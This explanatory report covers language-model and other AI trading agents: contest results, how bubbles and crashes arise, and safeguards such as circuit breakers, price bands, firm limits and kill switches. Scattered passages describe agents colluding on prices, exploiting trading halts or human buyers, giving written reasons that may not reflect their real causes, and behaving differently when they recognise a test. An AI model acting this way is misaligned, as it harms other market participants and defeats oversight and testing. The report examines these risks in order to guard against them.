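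Qwen3 Max finished with $12,231 and DeepSeek with $10,489, according to ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*. The other four lost between 42% and 59% of their money, and GPT-5 came last with $4,126. Together the six models turned $60,000 into about $42,300.

These results are very weak evidence about the models' skill. If every model had an even chance of making a profit, at least four of the six would lose money about a third of the time. The models also traded in the same market during the same two weeks, so one price move could hurt several of them at once. In Benzinga's *ChatGPT Lost 63% Trying To Trade Crypto*, Nof1's founder said that language models handle series of numbers badly, and numbers were all the context they had. He planned a more statistically rigorous second round.

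The contest is more useful as a check on whether models trade alike. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* reports that Grok, GPT-5 and Gemini were keener to sell short than the others, while Claude rarely did so. Models from different companies can therefore trade differently on the same prompts. With only one copy of each, the contest could not show whether copies of one model trade alike, and accounts of $10,000 are too small to move a major cryptocurrency's price. The University of Hong Kong's business school has built a similar contest for ten families of models in live currency markets, described in *Who Is the Best AI FX Trader?*

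### How the four kinds of trader compare

The table describes typical traders of each kind. Many real systems are hybrids, like the currency dealer's.

| | People | Fixed-rule programs | Reinforcement-learning traders | Language-model agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Seconds to days | Often thousandths of a second or less | Fast once trained | Seconds to minutes |
| Reading text | Yes, slowly | Only in ways a programmer foresaw | Usually none | Yes, in bulk |
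| Adapting to others | Through experience | Only when somebody rewrites the rules | Through training, sometimes while trading | Through whatever history and notes they receive |
| Planning | Yes | Only what the programmer wrote | Only if the design allows it | Yes, often in writing |
| Obedience to instructions | Partial | Complete and literal | They pursue a reward instead | High, sometimes despite losses |
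| Common origin | Similar education and news | Similar strategies | Similar methods and training data | A few companies' models |
| Risk from false text | High | Low unless they read news | Low unless they read news | High, and copies may share the error |
| Checking their reasons | They can explain, perhaps wrongly | Their owner can read the code | Difficult | They write reasons, which may not be the real cause |

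### Slower than the fastest programs

If high-frequency firms worsened the 2010 crash, they did so by passing the same futures contracts among themselves within seconds. An agent that needs several seconds to write an answer can't trade this way, so this behavior may not carry over to language models.

A trader who makes decisions slowly can still start a rapid crash. In 2010 a mutual fund company, and in 2022 a Citigroup trader, made a single decision at human speed and left a program to carry it out. A language-model agent could do the same if it chose a selling program with no price limit.

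Agents might also react quickly enough to help limit a crash. Long-term investors had only minutes to judge whether the 2010 fall was a mistake, but an agent could search the news, find no reason for the fall and place a buy order within one minute. This idea is untested, and an agent's owner might not have allowed it to buy during a 5% fall.

### Text as a common trigger

Language-model agents can all react directly to an article, while a program that watches only prices cannot react until somebody else's trades have moved the price.

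At a conference in May 2026, the venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky described prediction markets in which people bet on whether a public figure would say particular words at a press conference (Atlanta Fed, *Policy Session 4*, 2026). They bet too much on words they had heard of, so betting against every word on the list was profitable. About two hours after *The Wall Street Journal* described this, many newly written programs began making the same bet. Kedrosky offered no data, and people seem to have built these programs with AI's help, so this is not clear evidence of agents acting by themselves. The programs' bets presumably made the odds more accurate.

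A common trigger, such as an article, should shrink bubbles of the kind in Abreu and Brunnermeier's model because it can alert all the professional traders at about the same time, although they would then also sell together. But an enthusiastic article can also make many agents buy at once, raising the price and leading trend followers to buy too.

Variety in the data would weaken both effects. The economist Thierry Foucault told the same Atlanta Fed panel that one marketplace offers investors more than 4,000 data sets, so funds that use the same algorithm can still receive different signals. Retail agents have less choice. Robinhood announced 11 outside providers for its agents, one of which tracks the stocks people discuss on social media. If agents buy those stocks and the rising prices lead to more discussion, this creates a feedback loop through text as well as prices. Nobody has measured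 such a loop among trading agents.

Reading also exposes agents to lies. A program that trades only on prices can be misled by fake orders (spoofing), but not directly by a fake article. In the experiment by Ross and colleagues, false comments were enough to make language models sell an asset that was already underpriced.

### Learning, planning and obedience

FMSB describes a danger specific to programs that learn from the market while trading in it. Such a program may mistake the effect of its own trades for a signal. Suppose buying 1,000 shares raises the price by 0.10, and the program has learned to buy 800 shares for every 0.10 rise. After buying 1,000 shares, it would buy 800 more, then 640, and so on, for a total of 5,000. If it had learned to buy 1,000 or more for every 0.10 rise, it would keep buying until it hit a limit. Bastianello and Fontanier attribute the same mistake to uninformed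 investors, but here a single trader is enough to cause the repeated buying. FMSB's case is hypothetical, and firms' existing controls on order size would stop the buying early.

The ability to plan matters when there are trend followers to exploit, as in Dou's simulations, but no live contest has shown language models trying to exploit them. AI agents also follow instructions, so their effect on the market depends on what their owners tell them to do. If thousands of customers tell their agents to buy whatever is rising, the market gains thousands of trend followers.

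Language models may also have learned people's tendency to misjudge both trivial and serious events. Kedrosky's group gave models thinly disguised versions of seven financial turning points, going back to the Great Depression. The models tended to overreact to trivial events and to assume that serious crises would resolve themselves. Agents like these would add to everyday price swings and be slow to leave a bubble, but they would be less likely to join a panic. Kedrosky called the work purely experimental.

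### Common origin

Shared models and data were already a problem for quantitative funds in 2007, but those funds built their own systems. ESMA found that 81% of generative AI uses relied on commercial models. In the demonstration Roberts watched, Robinhood customers could choose between two OpenAI models and one from Anthropic, and the cheaper OpenAI model is free until the end of 2026. Free access gives customers a reason to pick the same model, even if it has weaknesses.

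Simulations differ on how many such agents a market can have before it becomes unstable. Kedrosky described one in which trading became synchronised, with repeated crises, once AI traders made up about 6% of the market. In Kohli's simulation, the damage grew gradually, even as agents' share of the market rose to 15%. The difference may arise because Kedrosky's agents monitor the whole market in real time and pursue the same profits, while Kohli's mostly act on their own views of companies. Kedrosky gave too few details to tell which simulation is more realistic.

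### Asymmetric understanding

Brunnermeier argues that AI agents could make markets less stable simply because people can't interpret what they do. Economists usually worry about asymmetric information, where one trader knows a fact that another doesn't, such as a company's next profit figure, but both would understand it in the same way. Brunnermeier describes a different problem, asymmetric understanding, where one side can predict how the other will respond, but the other side's best explanation of the first side's behavior is systematically wrong.

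His example comes from the board game Go. In 2016 the program AlphaGo made a move against the champion Lee Sedol that expert commentators at first took for a mistake, but it helped AlphaGo win the game. The asymmetry disappeared once people worked out the reasoning behind the move, so it lasts only as long as nobody can explain the program's decisions in terms people understand.

A price fall may attract fewer buyers when traders cannot tell why AI agents are selling. Suppose the price of an asset worth 60 drops to 54. Either the sellers are mistaken and the asset is still worth 60, or they have learned that it is now worth only 48. A trader who recognises a burst of automatic stop-loss orders may put the chance of bad news at 10%. The asset's expected value is then 58.80, so buying at 54 is attractive. A trader who does not know why AI agents are selling may put the chance at 50%. The expected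 value is then 54, so there is no reason to buy.

Even a trader who is sure that a price is too low may have to sell before it recovers. If AI agents could push the price even lower first, a trader with a short horizon has good reason not to buy. With fewer buyers, each further sale moves the price more. By this argument, human traders fail to stop a fall that AI agents started or amplified, and Brunnermeier thinks they may amplify it too.

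Brunnermeier presents this as an extreme scenario to prepare for, and thinks that AI's advantages probably outweigh the risks.

### Markets were opaque before AI

The argument about liquidity requires only that people can't see how AI agents make decisions, not that the agents understand people. Earlier markets are therefore a fair test of it, because traders in those markets couldn't read one another's minds or see a rival's code either.

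Those markets often recovered before anyone had explained the falls. Traders bought E-minis in 2010 and pounds in 2016 long before investigators published any account of what had happened. They needed only a rough judgement that the price was too low. These cases overstate how often markets recover, though, because a fall counts as a flash crash only if the price recovers, and a fall in which nobody dares to buy looks like an ordinary decline.

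The 2010 crash also offers some support for Brunnermeier, if the late reports of SPY trades made traders leave the market. Confusion would then have reduced liquidity for a few crucial minutes, though buyers later returned.

Brunnermeier answers the general objection with the example of aspirin, which doctors used for seven decades before anyone explained how it worked. This was safe because aspirin's effects were stable and it did not adapt to the doctors. Similarly, a rule such as "buy after an unexplained fall" can work if falls usually reverse. But AI agents might learn that people follow this rule and keep selling to them until those people lose enough money to abandon it. His case is therefore stronger for agents that adapt strategically than for agents that are merely hard to explain.

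It is doubtful that current agents can outguess people in this way. The losses in Alpha Arena are slight evidence against it, at least for the models of 2025. Brunnermeier also cites a 2025 study by Anand and colleagues in which Q-learning programs coordinated more than language models, whose behaviour was varied and unpredictable. By his definition, an erratic program understands people no better than they understand it.

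Programs can also act as buyers. They already supply much of the liquidity in large markets, and the language models that Ross and colleagues tested moved prices towards the asset's value when they could see an estimate of it. Liquidity falls only if these programs do not replace the people who leave.

The clearest difference is that an AI agent's trades are harder to explain after a crash. After the 2010 flash crash, investigators could read the selling program's rule and work out what it had done. A language-model agent leaves a written explanation, but Brunnermeier points out that this is another output of the model and may not describe what caused the trade. To find the cause, investigators would have to rerun the agent with different inputs, and its owner might already have replaced the model.

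### Which earlier findings carry over

Findings that depend on how an exchange works, or on arithmetic, apply to any kind of trader, but those that depend on human psychology or on a program's speed need new evidence before they can be applied to AI agents.

| Earlier finding | Does it apply to language-model agents? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A large order can crash the price in a thin order book | Yes | The exchange matches orders in the same way whoever sends them |
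| Automatic selling after a fall deepens it | Yes, for agents with such rules | The rule triggers the sale, whatever the model's view |
| Too many strong trend followers make a price unstable | Yes | The threshold is the same, but each model extrapolates differently |
| Fast firms pass contracts around during a crash | No, unless agents launch fast programs | Language models are too slow |
| Most groups of people form bubbles when their forecasts set the price | No | Some models always formed bubbles in this market and others never did |
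| Experience makes bubbles less likely | Untested | A new copy has only the experience that its owner supplies |
| Buyers return after an unexplained crash | Untested | Adaptive agents might exploit them |
| Funds with similar methods sell together | Plausible, but untested with real money | No live contest has run many copies of one model |

Results for language models also go out of date faster than results for people. Economists still use Smith, Suchanek and Williams's 1988 experiment as a guide to human traders, but the tendency to form bubbles almost disappeared between Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.3. A firm that updates its agents' model may therefore change how they trade without changing their instructions.

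## Which safeguards limit bubbles and crashes among AI agents?

The main safeguards against crashes are trading halts, price bands and limits on what a firm's programs may do. They apply to AI agents and other traders alike, because an exchange or broker can enforce them without knowing whether a person or a program decided on an order. Nearly all of them deal with sudden falls, and very few affect a price that drifts away from fundamental value over months.

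| What goes wrong | Safeguard | Type of instability |
|---|---|---|
| Buy orders run out for a few minutes | Market-wide halts, price bands | Fast collapse |
| A program sends orders nobody intended | Order and position limits, shut-off controls | Fast collapse |
| Market makers withdraw | Duties to keep quoting | Fast collapse |
| Many agents sell on the same signal | Varied risk rules, slower trading | Fast collapse |
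| Traders chase a rising price | Short selling, limits on borrowing, agents' training and instructions | Slow bubble |

Duties to keep quoting prices are a limited safeguard. EU rules require firms whose programs act as market makers to post prices for at least half of the trading day, but excuse them in exceptional circumstances such as extreme volatility, when other traders most need their quotes.

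### Market-wide halts

American exchanges introduced market-wide circuit breakers in 1988, after the 1987 crash. They tightened the rules after May 2010, when the Dow fell about 9% below its previous close without triggering a halt. The current rules compare the S&P 500 with its previous day's close.

| Fall in the S&P 500 | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 15-minute halt | No halt |
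| 13% | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 20% | Market closes for the day | Market closes for the day |

A halt gives investors time to find out why prices fell and to place orders. This helps most when willing buyers exist but have not yet arrived, as may have happened in 2010, when the E-mini recovered after a five-second pause. A halt cannot restore the price of an asset whose underlying value has fallen.

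In March 2020, the 7% rule halted American trading on four days, and none of the four falls reached 13%. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded the next year that the halts had calmed the market without doing harm. However, the exchanges were judging their own rule, and nobody can observe how the market would have moved on those days without it.

China had a much worse experience with circuit breakers. On 4 January 2016 it introduced one that paused trading for 15 minutes when the CSI 300 share index moved by 5% and closed the market at 7%. The index fell through both limits that day and on 7 January, when the market closed about two minutes after reopening. Regulators suspended the rule that evening. Because the limits were only two percentage points apart, anyone who wanted to sell had to hurry after the first halt, before the market closed. But investors had other reasons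 to sell, including the coming end of a ban on sales by large shareholders, and the index fell by about another 5% on 11 January, with no breaker in force.

In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov, Jiang Wang and Hao Xing explain why an approaching halt can speed up selling even if nobody panics. Suppose a fund owns shares worth 100, bought with 20 of its own money and 80 of borrowed money. While the market is open, it can limit its losses by selling as the price falls. During a halt it cannot sell, and if the market reopens 20% lower, it has lost all its own money. To survive a reopening 25% lower, it can own shares worth at most 20/0.25 = 80, so it has to sell shares worth 20 before the halt. Other funds with borrowed money do the same, and their sales bring the halt closer. Economists call this the magnet effect.

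In their model, the circuit breaker lowers the share price, makes it more volatile and raises the chance of reaching the threshold that triggers a halt. However, the model's market never has a temporary shortage of buyers, so it leaves out the main argument for halts, which is that they give buyers time to arrive.

Brunnermeier thinks AI traders could exploit trading halts, for example by triggering one to freeze out rivals or by taking positions to profit from the reopening auction. This is conjecture, but programs in the simulations described earlier learned to profit from other traders' predictable behaviour.

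### Price bands for single shares

Since 2013 American exchanges have also limited how fast each share's price can move. Most large companies' shares cannot trade more than 5% above or below their average price over the previous five minutes, and for most smaller companies the limit is 10%. The limits are wider for very cheap shares, and for many shares near the close.

In the thin order book from the first section, an order to sell 500 shares pushed the bid from 59.90 to 48. If the recent average is 60, the band's lower limit is 57. The order sells 100 shares at 59.90 and 100 at 59.00, and the other 300 wait at 57 instead of selling at 55 and 48. If buyers do not take them within 15 seconds, trading in the share pauses for five minutes. The band prevents the crash without anyone having to judge what the share is worth.

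Price bands can disrupt trading when many shares hit them at once. According to the SEC, there were 1,278 trading halts in 471 American shares and funds on the morning of 24 August 2015, after a steep fall in Chinese shares. Some exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares, fell much further than their holdings. One consumer goods fund fell by about a third while the shares it held fell by about a tenth. Market makers normally close such gaps by buying the fund and selling the shares, but they could not sell shares that were halted or had not yet opened. The S&P 500 did not fall by the 7% needed to trigger a market-wide halt. Exchanges later changed how they reopen halted shares.

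### What works against slow bubbles

A share that rises 1% a day goes from 60 to 300 in 162 trading days without coming near the limit of a 5% price band, because the band moves up with the price. Market-wide circuit breakers halt trading only when prices fall.

Price limits may even encourage bubbles. In 1993 Ronald King, Vernon Smith and two colleagues added limits on price changes to the laboratory market in which Smith had first found bubbles. The bubbles lasted longer, perhaps because participants felt protected from a sudden fall. When the price broke, it dropped to the limit and nobody would buy. The experiments were small and the traders were people, so it is unknown whether AI agents would respond to price limits in the same way.

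In the same experiments, letting inexperienced traders borrow to buy made bubbles larger, which supports limits on borrowing. Short selling lets traders who think the price is too high bet against it, which corrects overpricing but doesn't reliably produce the right price. When Ernan Haruvy and Charles Noussair allowed short selling in similar markets in 2006, prices came down, but they fell below fundamental value when traders could short a lot.

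Designers can also modify the AI agents themselves. Prompts about fundamental value reduced overpricing among language models, and reinforcement-learning traders that had encountered bubbles in training made later bubbles smaller. Both remedies require the agent's owner to choose them, and an agent that does not buy into a boom may earn less than its rivals for months.

### Limits on each firm's programs

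Rules for firms address mistakes that start with one program. Under the SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010, brokers with direct access to an exchange must block orders that exceed preset financial limits or look like errors. EU rules in force since 2018 go further, requiring firms to check each order's price, value and quantity before sending it, limit how often a program can repeat a strategy without human permission, and be able to cancel all their unfilled orders at once. Firms must also test whether an algorithm could contribute to disorderly trading.

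Without such controls in place, Knight Capital, an American trading firm, lost more than $460 million in 2012. It had installed new software on seven of its eight servers. On the morning of 1 August, a setting meant for the new software reactivated old code on the eighth. The old code did not detect that customers' orders had already been filled, so it kept sending more. In about 45 minutes, while handling 212 customer orders, Knight sent millions of orders and traded 397 million shares.

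Knight's staff did not know where the fault was, and they made it worse by removing the new software from the seven servers that were working properly. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but the SEC found that Knight had not connected the account to any control that could stop orders. By the end, the firm had bought $3.5 billion of some shares and sold $3.15 billion of others. A working limit would have stopped the program without anyone having to understand the error. That matters even more with a language model, because nobody can tell from its code why it trades as it does.

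Firm-level limits do much less against agents that work as intended. If a hundred firms each let an agent sell $50 million of futures, the agents can sell $5 billion together without any agent exceeding its limit. That is more than the mutual fund company sold in 2010 through an order that was also intentional.

### What authorities propose for AI agents

In June 2026 Breeden argued that authorities should ask not only whether each firm uses its models well, but also whether the whole system can contain agents' behaviour. She wanted the Bank of England's simulation work to explore guardrails, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, that would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She raised these ideas as research questions and did not propose rules.

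She also raised the possibility of including public policy aims in agents' objectives. The designer of a reinforcement-learning trader could subtract a penalty from its reward for every trade that moves the price. If a trade earns 100 and moves the price by 2%, a penalty of 60 per percentage point reduces the reward to −20, so the program learns to avoid such trades. But the same penalty would discourage a trader from buying an asset worth 60 at 48, which is the kind of trade that ends a crash. A better penalty would apply only to trades that push the price away from the asset's value, but designers rarely know that value outside a laboratory. A firm that adopted the penalty when its competitors did not would also lose profits to them.

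The Bank of England's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) says that recent incidents have shown how hard it is to control agents, both individually and in groups. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the Bank's Financial Policy Committee still considers the use of agents in systemically important functions limited, but wants safeguards to increase as firms give agents more authority. In a survey published in October, 46% of responding firms used agents that could act within set restrictions, and 2% used agents with broad autonomy. The survey covered financial services generally, so these figures are not specific to trading.

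Jonathan Hall, a member of that committee, has been warning about trading agents since 2024, when he said that heads of trading would be held responsible for them (Global Trading, *Monsters in the deep?*). In October 2025 he told Parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). In a November 2026 speech, he warned that autonomous agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). The 2025 statement is compatible with his warnings because it described current use, while they concern what agents could do.

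Trading halts do not address collusion. Brunnermeier suggests replacing continuous trading with frequent auctions at random times and publishing less detailed data, so that agents cannot easily see which others have stopped colluding and punish them. This would disrupt the price-trigger collusion that Dou and colleagues found among Q-learning programs, but hiding information might instead lead agents to trade too cautiously, as the same programs learned to do when prices were noisy.

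In June 2026, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial authorities internationally, began consulting on 12 "sound practices" for AI. They include testing, continuous monitoring, human oversight and managing dependence on outside suppliers, with more demanding versions for large firms and important uses. The practices are options to choose from, not an international standard. The FSB recognises that shared models and data could lead to herding, but the practices are for individual firms, which cannot see what other firms' agents are about to do.

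Human oversight also has limits. Breeden considers it unrealistic to have a person involved in every action an agent takes. Brunnermeier adds that people who must approve too many trades stop checking them, and that a person who approves a trade nobody can explain takes the blame for it without regaining control.

### Shutting off the agents

Brunnermeier's main objection to a kill switch for AI trading is that it would remove the liquidity it is meant to protect. Suppose AI agents had posted all the buy orders that are in the first section's full order book but missing from its thin one. Switching the agents off would leave only the thin book, and a sale that would have lowered the bid by 0.3% would lower it by 20%.

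A sudden shut-off could also stop an agent after it has bought shares but before it has sold the futures that would hedge them. Its losses could then lead to demands for more collateral and further forced sales. An ordinary trading halt is safer in one respect, because it stops both buyers and sellers, whereas a switch that affects only AI agents leaves everyone else trading in a market with fewer participants.

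The objection is strongest when the agents are mainly market makers. If they are doing most of the selling, switching them off removes more sell orders than buy orders and could steady the price. A regulator would have to work out within minutes which was the case.

Brunnermeier would instead prepare separate trading venues in advance, one for slow, simple orders and another for fast trading dominated by AI. If the AI venue failed, people could keep trading on the other, and regulators could let essential business move there. Having this fallback would make a shut-off more credible. The slow venue would also preserve human trading skills. He compares the separation to a ship's watertight compartments and accepts that it makes markets less efficient in normal times.

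This plan calls for caution because separate venues would deliberately break a link between markets, and a similar break seems to have deepened the 2010 crash. Letting arbitrageurs trade across the two venues could allow a crash to spread between them, but stopping them would leave each venue with fewer buyers. It would also be hard to keep AI out of the slow venue, since a person can ask a model what to do and type in the order.

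### What a firm can do before deploying an agent

Experiments support testing an agent among different models that adapt to one another, as well as among copies of itself. Gemini-3-Flash kept the price at exactly 60 when it traded with its own copies, but followed the trend when the other five forecasters did. A test on past market data would not reveal this difference, because recorded prices do not respond to the agent.

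The tests need many runs. If a market forms a bubble with probability p, the chance that n runs all stay calm is (1 − p)^n. Even with a bubble rate of 39%, six runs would all stay calm 5% of the time. The bubble rate that gives the same 5% chance is about 10% for 30 runs and 1% for 300. Each run should also be long, since some of the mixed markets that formed bubbles were quiet for their first 25 periods.

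Some of the other traders should be trend followers, because Dou's planning programs learned to inflate prices when there were enough trend followers to exploit. The firm should vary their number and let them learn, as real ones might. It should also give the agents false comments like those that misled the language models in Ross and colleagues' market.

Profit is a poor measure of how an agent affects market stability. In the forecasting market, Gemini-3-Flash earned more than its competitors while making bubbles sharper. To measure this effect, a firm can run the same market with the agent and then with a simple trader in its place, and compare how far the price moves from fundamental value and how much it falls after an identical shock. The comparison shows whether the agent amplifies a fall or only trades during it.

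The case for position limits is inferred more from real failures, such as Knight's, than from experiments with AI agents. A limit set as a multiple of the agent's capital can force it to sell as the price falls, as portfolio insurers did in 1987. A limit on the number of shares doesn't force such sales, but the firm still needs enough capital to survive the loss.

The selling program in the 2010 crash treated trading volume as a measure of liquidity, and it is also reasonable to infer that agents should not do this. An agent could instead limit each minute's sales to a tenth of the contracts sought in buy orders near the current price, and stop selling if the price falls to a set minimum. With buy orders for 1,050 contracts, as at the low point of that crash, it would sell about 105 in the next minute. It would still need the minimum price because buy orders can be fake or disappear.

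A firm should repeat all these tests whenever it changes the model or the prompt, because either can change how an agent trades. Even then, a language model may behave differently if it recognises a test. The firm could start with small positions and compare the agent's live trades with its simulated ones, which would reveal some of these differences before they could move a market.
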